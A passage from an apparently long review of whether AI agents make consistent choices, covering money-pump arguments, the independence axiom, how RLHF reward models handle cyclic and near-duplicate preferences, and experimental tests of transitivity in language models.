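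Bales also thinks that money pumps do not cover all four axioms. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money pumps for three of them, but only something close to a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of a disaster, which may be unwise but is not a guaranteed loss. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, though he does not argue this in detail.

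He ends with the weaker, more defensible claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation mostly in situations that they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. So an AI could be consistent when it trades with people but inconsistent elsewhere.

### What the argument predicts about a bacterium

Even if an AI did maximise expected utility, we could not predict what it would do from that fact alone. Bales shows that an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple can be described as consistent. It may value a banana most at the first swap, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If an observer can assume any utility function, every possible sequence of actions maximises one. Similarly, a biologist who could assume any forecast could explain every pattern of foraging.

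Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had used this point in a 2018 essay to argue that coherence alone does not imply that an AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. A reviewer of the essay objected that the theorems become trivial only if one chooses a trivial notion of outcomes and resources. Even the bacterium *E. coli* has limited resources, and the reviewer expected coherence theorems to yield real predictions about how it swims in search of food. If the predictions failed, biologists would learn something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it.

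Shah agreed that the theorems have content once someone specifies a system and its resources. He objected to arguments about AI that assume only that it is intelligent. By the end he and the reviewer nearly agreed, though the reviewer still thought many readers had concluded that coherence arguments apply less often than they do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bacterium can spend energy on swimming or on making the proteins that digest food. If one more unit of energy would bring in three units of food when spent on swimming but only one when spent on digestion, the bacterium could gain by shifting energy to swimming. By the same reasoning as for the hospital administrator, a bacterium that gets as much food as possible should have no such shift left to make, a prediction that could turn out to be false.

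A prediction of this kind failed for the nematode worms that Katzen and colleagues tested, which did not maximise food. To make such a prediction about an AI system, someone would have to specify, before looking at its choices, what its resources are and what it is trying to get.

### The dispute over lotteries

In 2026 the argument turned to the independence axiom for lotteries, under which a part that two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. An agent that gives up this axiom is no longer an expected utility maximiser. Scott Garrabrant had already rejected the axiom in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. In the forum post *On The Independence Axiom*, a writer named Ihor went further and called for abandoning expected utility theory.

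Ihor defends a pattern of choices known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer €1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The two decisions differ only in whether an 89% chance shared by both options brings €1 million or nothing, so the pattern violates independence.

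Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of reaching a second stage, where it can have either €1 million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million. Beforehand, it prefers to plan on the gamble, which gives it a 10% chance of €5 million overall. If it reaches the second stage, however, it prefers the certain million. A seller can exploit this reversal by charging the agent a small fee to switch its plan from the million to the gamble, and another to switch back at the second stage. The agent loses at least one fee whatever happens.

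The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and if its choice at each stage depends only on what is still possible. Ihor proposes to keep the first condition and drop the second, an approach philosophers call resolute choice. His agent makes the best overall plan and sticks to it, so it takes the gamble at the second stage and pays no fee to switch back.

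Thornley raised four objections, two of them about resolute choice and its main alternative:

- Ihor had claimed that an agent could also escape money pumps by predicting its later choices and planning around them. Thornley replied that such an agent can still end up paying for something it could have had for free. In the example, it would foresee that it was going to take the million, and might pay someone in advance to remove that option. Ihor accepted this and corrected the post.
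- Several of the alternative theories that Ihor cited describe how people do choose, not how they should. Ihor replied that it was still telling that so many theories relax the same axiom.
- A resolute agent either acts against its preferences at the second stage or changes them, and changing them is no defence of the original ones. Ihor replied that an agent can care about its whole path through life, and that this preference never changes.
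- The Allais choices may not violate independence at all. Getting nothing after giving up a certain million is more disappointing than getting nothing in a lottery you would probably have lost anyway, so these are different outcomes. Ihor replied that if feelings can always be added to the outcomes, no choice could ever violate the axiom.

The last exchange is similar to the biologists' dispute over whether "A when C is present" is a different option from A. In both cases, the answer depends on whether there is independent evidence that the extra detail matters to the agent.

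Ihor also defends people who prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, a pattern called the Ellsberg paradox. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that such agents are open to money pumps under general conditions. Unlike the standard argument from backward induction, theirs does not assume that a rational agent expects to choose rationally after making an irrational choice.

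A commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked whether, in a free market with many kinds of smart AI agents, those that obey independence would gain more resources over time than those that do not. Nobody settled the question, but one person replied that the answer depends on how you measure success. A bet from the same discussion shows why. On each toss of a fair coin, the money staked grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%. The figures below are calculated for an agent that starts with $1 and plays 100 rounds.

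| Share of wealth bet each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | $131.50 | $0.005 |
| A quarter | $3.46 | $1.86 |

Betting everything gives the higher average because a few agents win enormous amounts, but most agents that do so are nearly ruined. In a market of such agents, a typical survivor would bet cautiously. However, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth would also bet a quarter each round, and it satisfies independence, so this result is not evidence against the axiom. Ihor responded to a similar objection by arguing that his preferred theory differs from logarithmic utility when gains add instead of multiplying. To show that markets penalise independence, someone would have to find a case where the two kinds of agent choose differently and the one that violates the axiom does better.

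### Where the pressure would act

A money pump costs an agent money only if the agent receives the sequence of offers and fails to see where it leads. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 1,000 purchases a day at $20 each, and one purchase in 10,000 completes a cycle that loses $1. The agent loses an average of ten cents a day to these cycles. Getting prices 0.1% lower would save $20 a day, so almost any other improvement would be worth more to the developer than removing the cycles.

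The calculation changes if someone looks for cycles deliberately. A rival who found one could take the agent around it 10,000 times a day and collect $300 at three cents a cycle. Software is more exposed to this than an ant colony, because an attacker with access to a copy can test it on thousands of menus in private. The developer could end the losses by stopping the agent from buying back anything it has just sold, but the agent would still lack a consistent ranking.

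Ordinary waste also gives agents a reason to be consistent, as in the hospital example. An agent that divides a budget among many tasks wastes some of it whenever it spends more on a result in one place than the same result would require in another, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. This is a better reason to expect consistency than the money pump, but it applies only to things the agent trades off against a shared budget. Developers may also make a system more consistent through reward training, without any exploiter.

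Records of deployed agents could show whether exploitation has any effect. An agent that repeatedly returned to the same holdings with less money, while prices and its information stayed the same, would be losing money to a cycle. No participant in these debates cites a deployed system that has done this. Some language models show cycles in tests, but a model that only answers questions holds nothing a seller could take.

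If exploitation makes systems more consistent, successive versions should improve faster on choices where others can profit from a cycle than on choices where nobody can. If they improve equally fast on both, the cause could just be greater general ability.

An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could let one copy of an agent trade with sellers who exploit its cycles and another copy trade with ordinary sellers, and update both according to their profits. The developer would then test both copies on single choices from new menus, with no earlier trades to remember. If the exploited copy had acquired a ranking, it should choose more consistently than the other. If it had only learned to refuse the last swap, it would still choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

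## What training does to the consistency of an artificial agent

Training could make an AI system's choices consistent even if nobody tried to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought more reward. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, so an action's value includes any later rewards it leads to.

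### When maximising reward produces a ranking

Suppose an agent chooses among A, B and C. Its reward is 10 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, whatever else is on the menu, and its choice doesn't affect what happens later. Once training is complete, the agent values each option at its reward on every menu and takes the option with the highest value. Its choices therefore satisfy transitivity and IIA. Biologists make the same argument about an animal whose options each add a fixed amount to its fitness.

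The argument also fails under the same conditions. If the menu predicts later rewards, an agent trained to collect as much food as possible will learn the same cycle as the foraging animal. The reward may also depend directly on the menu. For example, a shopping assistant may be rewarded whenever a customer accepts its recommendation. If customers accept A more often than B, but the reverse is true when a worse version of B is on display, the assistant will learn to recommend A without this decoy and B with it. Even with perfect training, the assistant violates IIA because its customers do.

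### Menus the agent has never met

Real training stops before every value is exact, and it never covers every menu. An agent that stores a separate value for each option on each menu has nine values to learn for A, B and C. If the true values are 10, 9 and 8, and the agent's six values for the three pairs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, it has about a 10% chance of ending up with a cycle, which it will then repeat in every test. If its training never included the pair of A and C, its choice there depends on its initial values. An agent that stores only one value per option can't have a cycle, although errors may give it the wrong ranking.

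*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which an algorithm learns when to replace an engine. The fixed record it learns from has 40 examples of each combination of decision and mileage, except replacement at high mileage, which never occurs. The cautious algorithm in the table is designed to lower the value it assigns to actions missing from the record.

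| Decision | True value | Value from a standard algorithm | Value from a cautious algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace at low mileage | 4.31 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Replace at high mileage | 4.31 | 0.00 | −2.78 |
| Keep at high mileage | 4.08 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Replacing the engine is worth the same at either mileage, but both algorithms learn very different values for the two because they store each value separately. Both would keep a worn engine that they should replace.

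A neural network calculates values from a description of the situation instead of storing them in a table. It uses the same parameters each time, so what it learns on one menu affects its values on others. But nothing forces it to give A the same value on two menus. On a new menu, its consistency depends on how well it generalises.

### Scores from human comparisons

Developers of language models usually have no formula for how good an answer is, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they show raters a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. The developers fit a reward model to these choices and use it to score new responses. They then train the language model with reinforcement learning to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

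The usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The response with the higher score wins more than half the time. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A has a higher score than C and must usually beat it too, so the formula builds in transitivity. The odds of A beating B are e^(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), so they depend only on the difference between the two scores.

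The model also follows the constant-ratio rule. If we write *v*(A) for e^*r*(A), the formula becomes *v*(A) ÷ (*v*(A) + *v*(B)), which is Luce's formula for a menu of two. When raters choose from a longer list, developers extend the model by summing *v* over the whole list in the denominator, as Luce did.

Real raters may not fit this model. If three equal groups of raters have the rankings of Anna, Ben and Carla, their votes form the same cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The standard method of fitting the scores makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third with the other, so it wins half overall. The three scores are therefore equal, and the reward model predicts an even split for every pair.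 More comparisons won't help, because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

### Near-duplicate responses

The red bus/blue bus problem also affects reward models. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that guesses someone's favourite pet, where "cat" and "feline" are as interchangeable as the two buses.

When a reward model obeys the constant-ratio rule, such duplicates can make it favour the less popular answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and each rater is indifferent between responses of the same kind. If a query contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular ones each get 30% of the choices and the third gets 40%. The reward model matches these shares by scoring the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model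 towards the kind that most raters like less. With one response of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the popular kind gets the higher score.

Xu and colleagues tested this with responses to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. They trained one reward model on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer each, and another on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers each. On new pairs of answers, the first reward model agreed with the simulated raters about 70% of the time, and the second less than half the time.

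When three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, which is less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The raters had the same preferences in both kinds of query. Someone who always prefers an informative answer has a consistent ranking, and the mistake comes from the reward model's assumption about how a group of people with different consistent rankings will choose.

Most developers used pairs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the flaw is not pronounced in that case. But they also found methods that fail with pairs. One, inclusive learning, scores each response by the language model's own probability of writing it. Suppose there are ten ways to phrase the popular answer and 100 ways to phrase the other, and raters prefer the popular one by 60 to 40. The method makes each popular phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other answer, so the popular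 answer appears with odds of 15 to 100, or 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expected the method to favour long answers because they have more possible phrasings than short ones.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that exact duplicates of a response are easy to handle, because a developer can pool their comparisons. But a language model seldom writes the same response twice. More often it replaces an adjective with a synonym or changes the grammar slightly, so a useful method has to handle near-copies too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes two requirements for such a method. A response and its near-copy should get nearly the same score, and adding the near-copy should hardly change the scores of the other responses.

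Standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet these requirements, even with pairs. The three groups of raters with cyclic votes show how it can fail when a near-copy of B is added. If raters still compare every pair equally often and split evenly between B and its copy, A has two rivals that it usually beats and one that usually beats it, while C has two that usually beat it. The scores, which were equal before, now rank A first, B and its copy next, and C last. The reward model predicts that A will beat C 58% of the time, but C actually beats A 67% of the time. As Rawat notes, scores fitted to a mixed group of raters depend on how the developer sampled the comparisons as well as on what the raters think. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that a weighted version of the training loss is robust to near-copies, as long as raters' preferences change gradually from one response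 to a similar one.

Rawat also presents a proof by Ge and colleagues that uses near-copies. It shows that if the score has to be a weighted sum of a response's features, Bradley–Terry training can produce a reward model that ranks one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. The model's ranking is still perfectly transitive.

### Training without a single ranking

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that one score per response is enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) describes and builds on the General Preference Model, which represents each response by a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle and beats those that lie less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle.

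This version can't represent a response that beats all three, because the points less than half a turn ahead of it never include the whole cycle. Longer lists of numbers help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room for an overall winner. They therefore add the two kinds of model together:

log-odds that A beats B = (*r*(A) − *r*(B)) + (a cyclic part).

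Suppose the cyclic part always lies between −1 and 1. If the best response scores 2 and the others score 0, the best response beats each of the others at least 73% of the time, but the others can still beat one another in a cycle.

The team first tested this on artificial data with four responses to each prompt, three of them in a cycle and one better than the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was best, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster than the General Preference Model and reached a higher final accuracy. The team then trained models on real preference data and scored them on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model picks out good responses. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, using the better of two sizes for each model that can represent cycles.

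| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Score plus cyclic part | 57.63 | 70.95 |

These gains are weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic. When Huang and colleagues removed single design features from their model, its average score changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so differences of about one point may have other causes. In addition, much of the benchmark covers subjects like mathematics and factual accuracy, where a cycle among good answers is unlikely.

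The two parts also overlap. The cyclic part contains no overall ranking only if the responses' positions average to zero. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part also contained an overall ranking, and its size does not measure how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response to train towards. Nash-style training instead searches for a policy (a rule for how often to give each response) that no other policy beats more than half the time. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more likely.

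For the three groups of raters, the solution is to give each of A, B and C a third of the time. If the language model gave A half the time and the others a quarter each, C would beat that mixture 54% of the time, and training would make C more common. The policy can therefore cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the solution, but this doesn't guarantee that the policy from the last round is close to it.

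They also propose a schedule that starts with the ordinary scores and gradually brings in the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a GPT model judges answers to difficult prompts, this method reached a win rate of 46.8%, against 40.9% for standard self-play with a Bradley–Terry model. But in the first round the ordinary scores count double and the cyclic part has no weight, and even by the third and last round the cyclic part has only 42% of its full weight. So the improvement may owe more to the emphasis on ordinary scores than to the cycles.

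Nash-style training can produce choices that violate every axiom in this debate. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the solution for any two of them is to give the winner every time, so the pairwise choices form a cycle. When all three are available, the solution gives each a third of the time. Adding C to the menu of A and B therefore raises B's share from zero to a third, which violates both regularity and the constant-ratio rule.

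*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares RLHF with maximal lotteries, which are mixtures of responses that no other mixture beats by majority vote. In a simulation with two options, RLHF almost always chose the one that most people preferred, but it switched to the other when a third option was added. The maximal lottery stayed with the majority's choice on both menus. The paper concludes that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA. That holds in the simulation, where the same option wins on both menus, but not when the majorities form a cycle.

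### Raters, reward model and trained agent

Someone who says a language model's preferences are consistent because of its training could mean that the raters were consistent, that the reward model is consistent, or that the trained agent is. These claims are easy to confuse, and none implies another.

A Bradley–Terry reward model is transitive even when the raters' majority preferences form a cycle, so its transitivity is no evidence that the raters' preferences are transitive.

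A reward model's transitivity does not necessarily carry over to the agent trained on it. A reward model scores a response to a particular prompt. When a user asks a language model to choose between A and B, the menu is part of the prompt, so the answer "A" has a separate score when the choice is between A and C. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore score "A" above "B" on one prompt, "B" above "C" on a second, and "C" above "A" on a third, without violating its own formula. An agent that maximised these scores perfectly would choose in a cycle. The formula guarantees transitivity only among responses to the same prompt. Any consistency across prompts has to come from generalisation, as it does for menus the agent did not see in training.

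The penalty for departing from the starting behaviour can also make a model's choices between responses differ from the reward model's ranking, even when training has fully succeeded. In Rawat's formula for the best policy under this penalty, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the response's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a language model starts by writing one response nine times as often as another, the rarer one scores 0.5 higher, and λ is 0.5. After training, the model still writes the lower-scoring response about 3.3 times as often as the other.

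The agent has to be tested directly. In March 2026 Rawat observed that nobody had run revealed-preference tests on agents trained by methods that allow cycles. One such test is the GARP test, which Katzen and colleagues used on worms. In a later paper, Huang and colleagues judged their agents by the quality of their answers. The review of revealed-preference tests on language models in Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) includes none on a Nash-trained agent. The gap therefore probably remains, though the review may have missed recent work.

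### Training for consistency directly

Andrews, an economist, proposes using the axioms in training, which would not require a human to say which choices are right. A developer would give a language model invented shopping problems with different prices and budgets, measure how far its choices are from satisfying GARP, and add that amount to the training loss as a penalty.

Suppose a model has €100 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs €2 and coffee €1, it buys 40 units of tea and 20 of coffee. When the prices are reversed, it buys 20 of tea and 40 of coffee. Each time, the other basket would have cost only €80, so the two choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget. Economists call this figure, 0.8, the critical cost efficiency index. The penalty is 1 minus the index, here 0.2.

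Andrews describes similar penalties for probabilities and for choices under uncertainty. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, its probabilities add up to 110%. The penalty is that a bettor who bets against both at those odds gains 5 cents for every euro staked, whatever the weather.

These measures are attractive because the underlying theorems give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for consistency. If a set of shopping choices passes GARP, no further test of the same choices could show them to be inconsistent. GARP tests a form of IIA as well as transitivity because it compares choices made from different budgets.

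But a model can satisfy GARP without having sensible preferences. If it always split its money equally between two goods, whatever they were, its choices would fit a utility function and the penalty would be zero. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalties only alongside other training. A model might also learn to be consistent only in problems that look like the training problems. To reduce this risk, he suggests describing each problem in several ways and having a second model search for problems that the first gets wrong. *Revealed Rationality* is a proposal and includes no training experiment.

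The closest experiment uses worked examples instead of a penalty. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studied six small language models that often changed their estimate of a probability when only the payoffs had changed, or acted against the estimate they had just given. In one problem, a model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. If the loss is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, the model should offer support whenever the chance is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9.1%.

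The experimenters first asked each model for its estimate without mentioning payoffs. They then trained it to keep that estimate and take the action with the lower expected cost. This made the models' decisions substantially more coherent, and the improvement often carried over to subjects and wordings not in the training data. But training that improves one kind of coherence can weaken another. Models trained to recognise problems with a missing cost became good at that but made worse decisions when all the costs were given. Every problem offered only two actions, so the experiment did not test whether adding a third would change the choice between them.

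## Tests of transitivity in language models

A language model doesn't get hungry, and it has no memory of earlier questions if each is asked in a new conversation. An experimenter can therefore test it on thousands of pairs of options, far more than any bird or bee could manage. But the model's answer often depends on which option the prompt lists first.

### Asking a model to choose

The usual method is forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The options included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They also asked each question with the options swapped, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

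Three options make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that answers at random is therefore transitive 75% of the time, so only a cycle rate well below 25% is evidence of a ranking. With seven options, a model is much less likely to pass the test by luck, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns, or 0.24%, are rankings.

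The rate of cycles expected by chance also depends on which triples the experimenter counts. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. GPT-4o's judgements formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The paper treats a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, because no choice between A and C can then form a cycle. If the count leaves out those triples, random answers would form cycles in at least a third of the rest, so the models' rates would be further below chance than they look.

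Order effects can produce cycles or hide them. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the experimenter shows it the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. If the last pair is A–C instead, the same model will seem to have a transitive ranking.

A milder bias can have the same effect on a model that does rank the options. Suppose a model assigns X, Y and Z values of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and adds 1 to whichever option comes first.

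| Pair | Choice in this order | Choice in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, Y | X (1 against 0.75) | Y (1.75 against 0) |
| Y, Z | Y (1.75 against 1.5) | Z (2.5 against 0.75) |
| X, Z | Z (1.5 against 1) | Z (2.5 against 0) |

The choices in the first column form a cycle, while those in the second give the true ranking. Averaging the two orders removes the cycle but also makes X and Y look equally good, and Y and Z too.

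After collecting the answers, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility model to them. It treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model predicts that A will win 84% of the time. The option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the formula builds in weak stochastic transitivity. The evidence for a utility function therefore comes from how well the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit.

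### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the team used a procedure that picked the most informative pairs to ask about. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%. Larger models also expressed more confident preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

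Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations, and in the larger models it worked nearly as well as the fitted utilities. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these emerge as models grow. For example, they calculate from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

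The low cycle rate is good evidence that large models' answers are far from random, but it partly measures how decisive the models are, as it did with the marmosets. If an agent has a fixed ranking and follows it in 90% of its choices, sampled choices will form a cycle 9% of the time. If it follows the ranking in 99% of them, the figure drops to 1%. A model's cycle rate can therefore fall because it follows its ranking more often, even if the ranking itself doesn't change.

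The team treats rising confidence as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between two options also has complete preferences. An experimenter could tell indifference from incomparability by making one option slightly better, as in the example of the Fabergé egg and the extra dollar, and checking whether the agent then prefers it.

Sampling triples at random also makes the test easier to pass. Cycles are more likely among options that are close in value, and most outcomes on a list that includes both pet parrots and property rights for AIs will differ greatly in value. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% cycle rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

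### Seven kinds of wrongdoing

Wasson and colleagues looked for cycles in a narrower set of choices, where the options were closer in severity. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador in Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans. The experimenters divided the acts into six groups by severity, each with one act for each principle, and presented every pair within a group in both orders. This gave 12 data sets of 21 choices for each model.

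They compared each data set with three accounts of how a transitive chooser might vary:

- It has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair, which is weak stochastic transitivity.
- It has one ranking and follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- It draws a ranking at random for each choice, as in a random utility model.

Neither the first account nor the third implies the other. A model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, satisfies the first but fails the third, because any ranking with A over B and B over C also has A over C. The agent with three moods satisfies the third but fails the first.

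The table shows how many data sets fitted each account.

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues describe this as partial and unstable structure, and argue that most of these models do not yet show the consistency that weighing moral values would require. Their data are closer to those in *Utility Engineering* than their opposite-sounding conclusion suggests. The models' majority choices formed a ranking of the seven options 60% of the time, compared with 0.24% for random majorities. The paper lists 39 of the 2,100 triples, or 1.9%, as cyclic. In 15 of the 24 data sets that failed the first test, only one of the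 35 triples was cyclic.

A single cycle still shows that no utility function fits all seven options, but the test allows no margin for indifference. If a model chooses each of three options over the next in a cycle 51% of the time, it fails, even though it may have no real preference among them. DeepSeek's choices often followed a ranking, but only weakly, so small changes could easily create or remove a cycle.

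Failures on the mixture test may be even smaller. Suppose a model chooses A over B 99.9% of the time, B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time. Any mixture of rankings that matches the first two rates must put A over C at least 99.8% of the time, so this model fails by 0.8 percentage points. At least two of GPT-5.2's data sets failed the mixture test even though they followed one ranking at least 90% of the time.

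The order effects are more damaging. Each model had six groups of acts, giving 30 comparisons in total between the original and reversed orders. Reversing the order changed whether the choices passed the first test in eight comparisons, and changed the ranking or the violations in 26. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, but last in four of the reversed-order rankings. In one group, reversing the order nearly reversed Grok's ranking. A model with this sort of bias may pass a transitivity test in one order and still have no stable ranking of which acts are worse.

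When the experimenters averaged each model's 12 data sets, the choices of four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test. In all four models' rankings, physical harm came first and disloyalty last. Gemini's averaged data passed the mixture test, although each of its 12 data sets failed it. Averaging can produce a pass from data sets that fail, whereas data sets that all pass always have an average that passes, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

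Averaging data sets can create or hide violations of weak stochastic transitivity. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one data set has A chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 90%. In a second, the figures are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each data set fits a ranking, but the averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

Whether to average depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If presentation order only adds a bonus to the first option, averaging the two orders removes that bonus and leaves the underlying ranking, which is a good reason for the procedure in *Utility Engineering*. Averaging over groups of acts is harder to justify because the groups involve different questions. But a user who asks only once sees the result of one order, including its bias.

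### Thinking before answering

All five models in the moral study answered without writing out any reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without this kind of deliberation, testing completeness, transitivity, and the continuity and independence axioms for lotteries. Across several model families, the proportion of decisions that satisfied the axioms was consistently higher for models that reasoned first. The team considered models without deliberation too unreliable to include in its later estimates of utility.

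Because the score combines four axioms, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from transitivity or completeness. Deliberation may improve moral choices less than choices between gambles. A model that deliberates about whether to take $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100 can calculate that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it. If it does this for every pair of gambles, its choices must be transitive, because it has put all the gambles on one scale. No such formula exists for comparing cruelty to cats with a joke about Americans.

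Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions in models, either through the prompt or by changing their internal activations. Both methods lowered the score modestly, and stronger interventions lowered it more. In a separate test, a model prompted to be fearful almost never gambled. This preference can be consistent, but it differs from the model's usual one. An experimenter who pooled answers from fearful and neutral prompts could therefore find violations that neither set contains, as could one who pooled choices from hungry and sated animals.

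### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that models may contain several rankings even without such prompts. People with different values wrote the text models learn from, and the raters who judge models' answers disagree too. If each answer follows one of several rankings, the pooled answers can form a cycle, as Anna, Ben and Carla's votes did.

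The study tested seven models with openly available weights on four tasks: choosing which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people should be sacrificed when a car is out of control, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model was tested on all 1,225 pairs in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. Random letters served as labels.

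The researchers first checked whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. Under the noisy-ranking models they considered, the choice percentages would have to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. They measured how far the percentages fell short of that condition on average, and subtracted the shortfall expected from sampling. Even with wording and order held fixed, the remaining shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. One violation was a full cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

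However, most violations of strong stochastic transitivity need not be cycles, and they do not rule out the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used. That model gives each option its own variance, whereas Chawla and colleagues assume that every item is equally noisy. In the earlier example, A beat B 84% of the time. If we add an option C with a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 10, B beats C 51% of the time and A beats C only 63% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the means still form a single ranking.

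Next, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

P(A over B) = the sum over *k* of π*ₖ* × [α*ₖ* ÷ 2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ*ₖ*(A) − θ*ₖ*(B))))].

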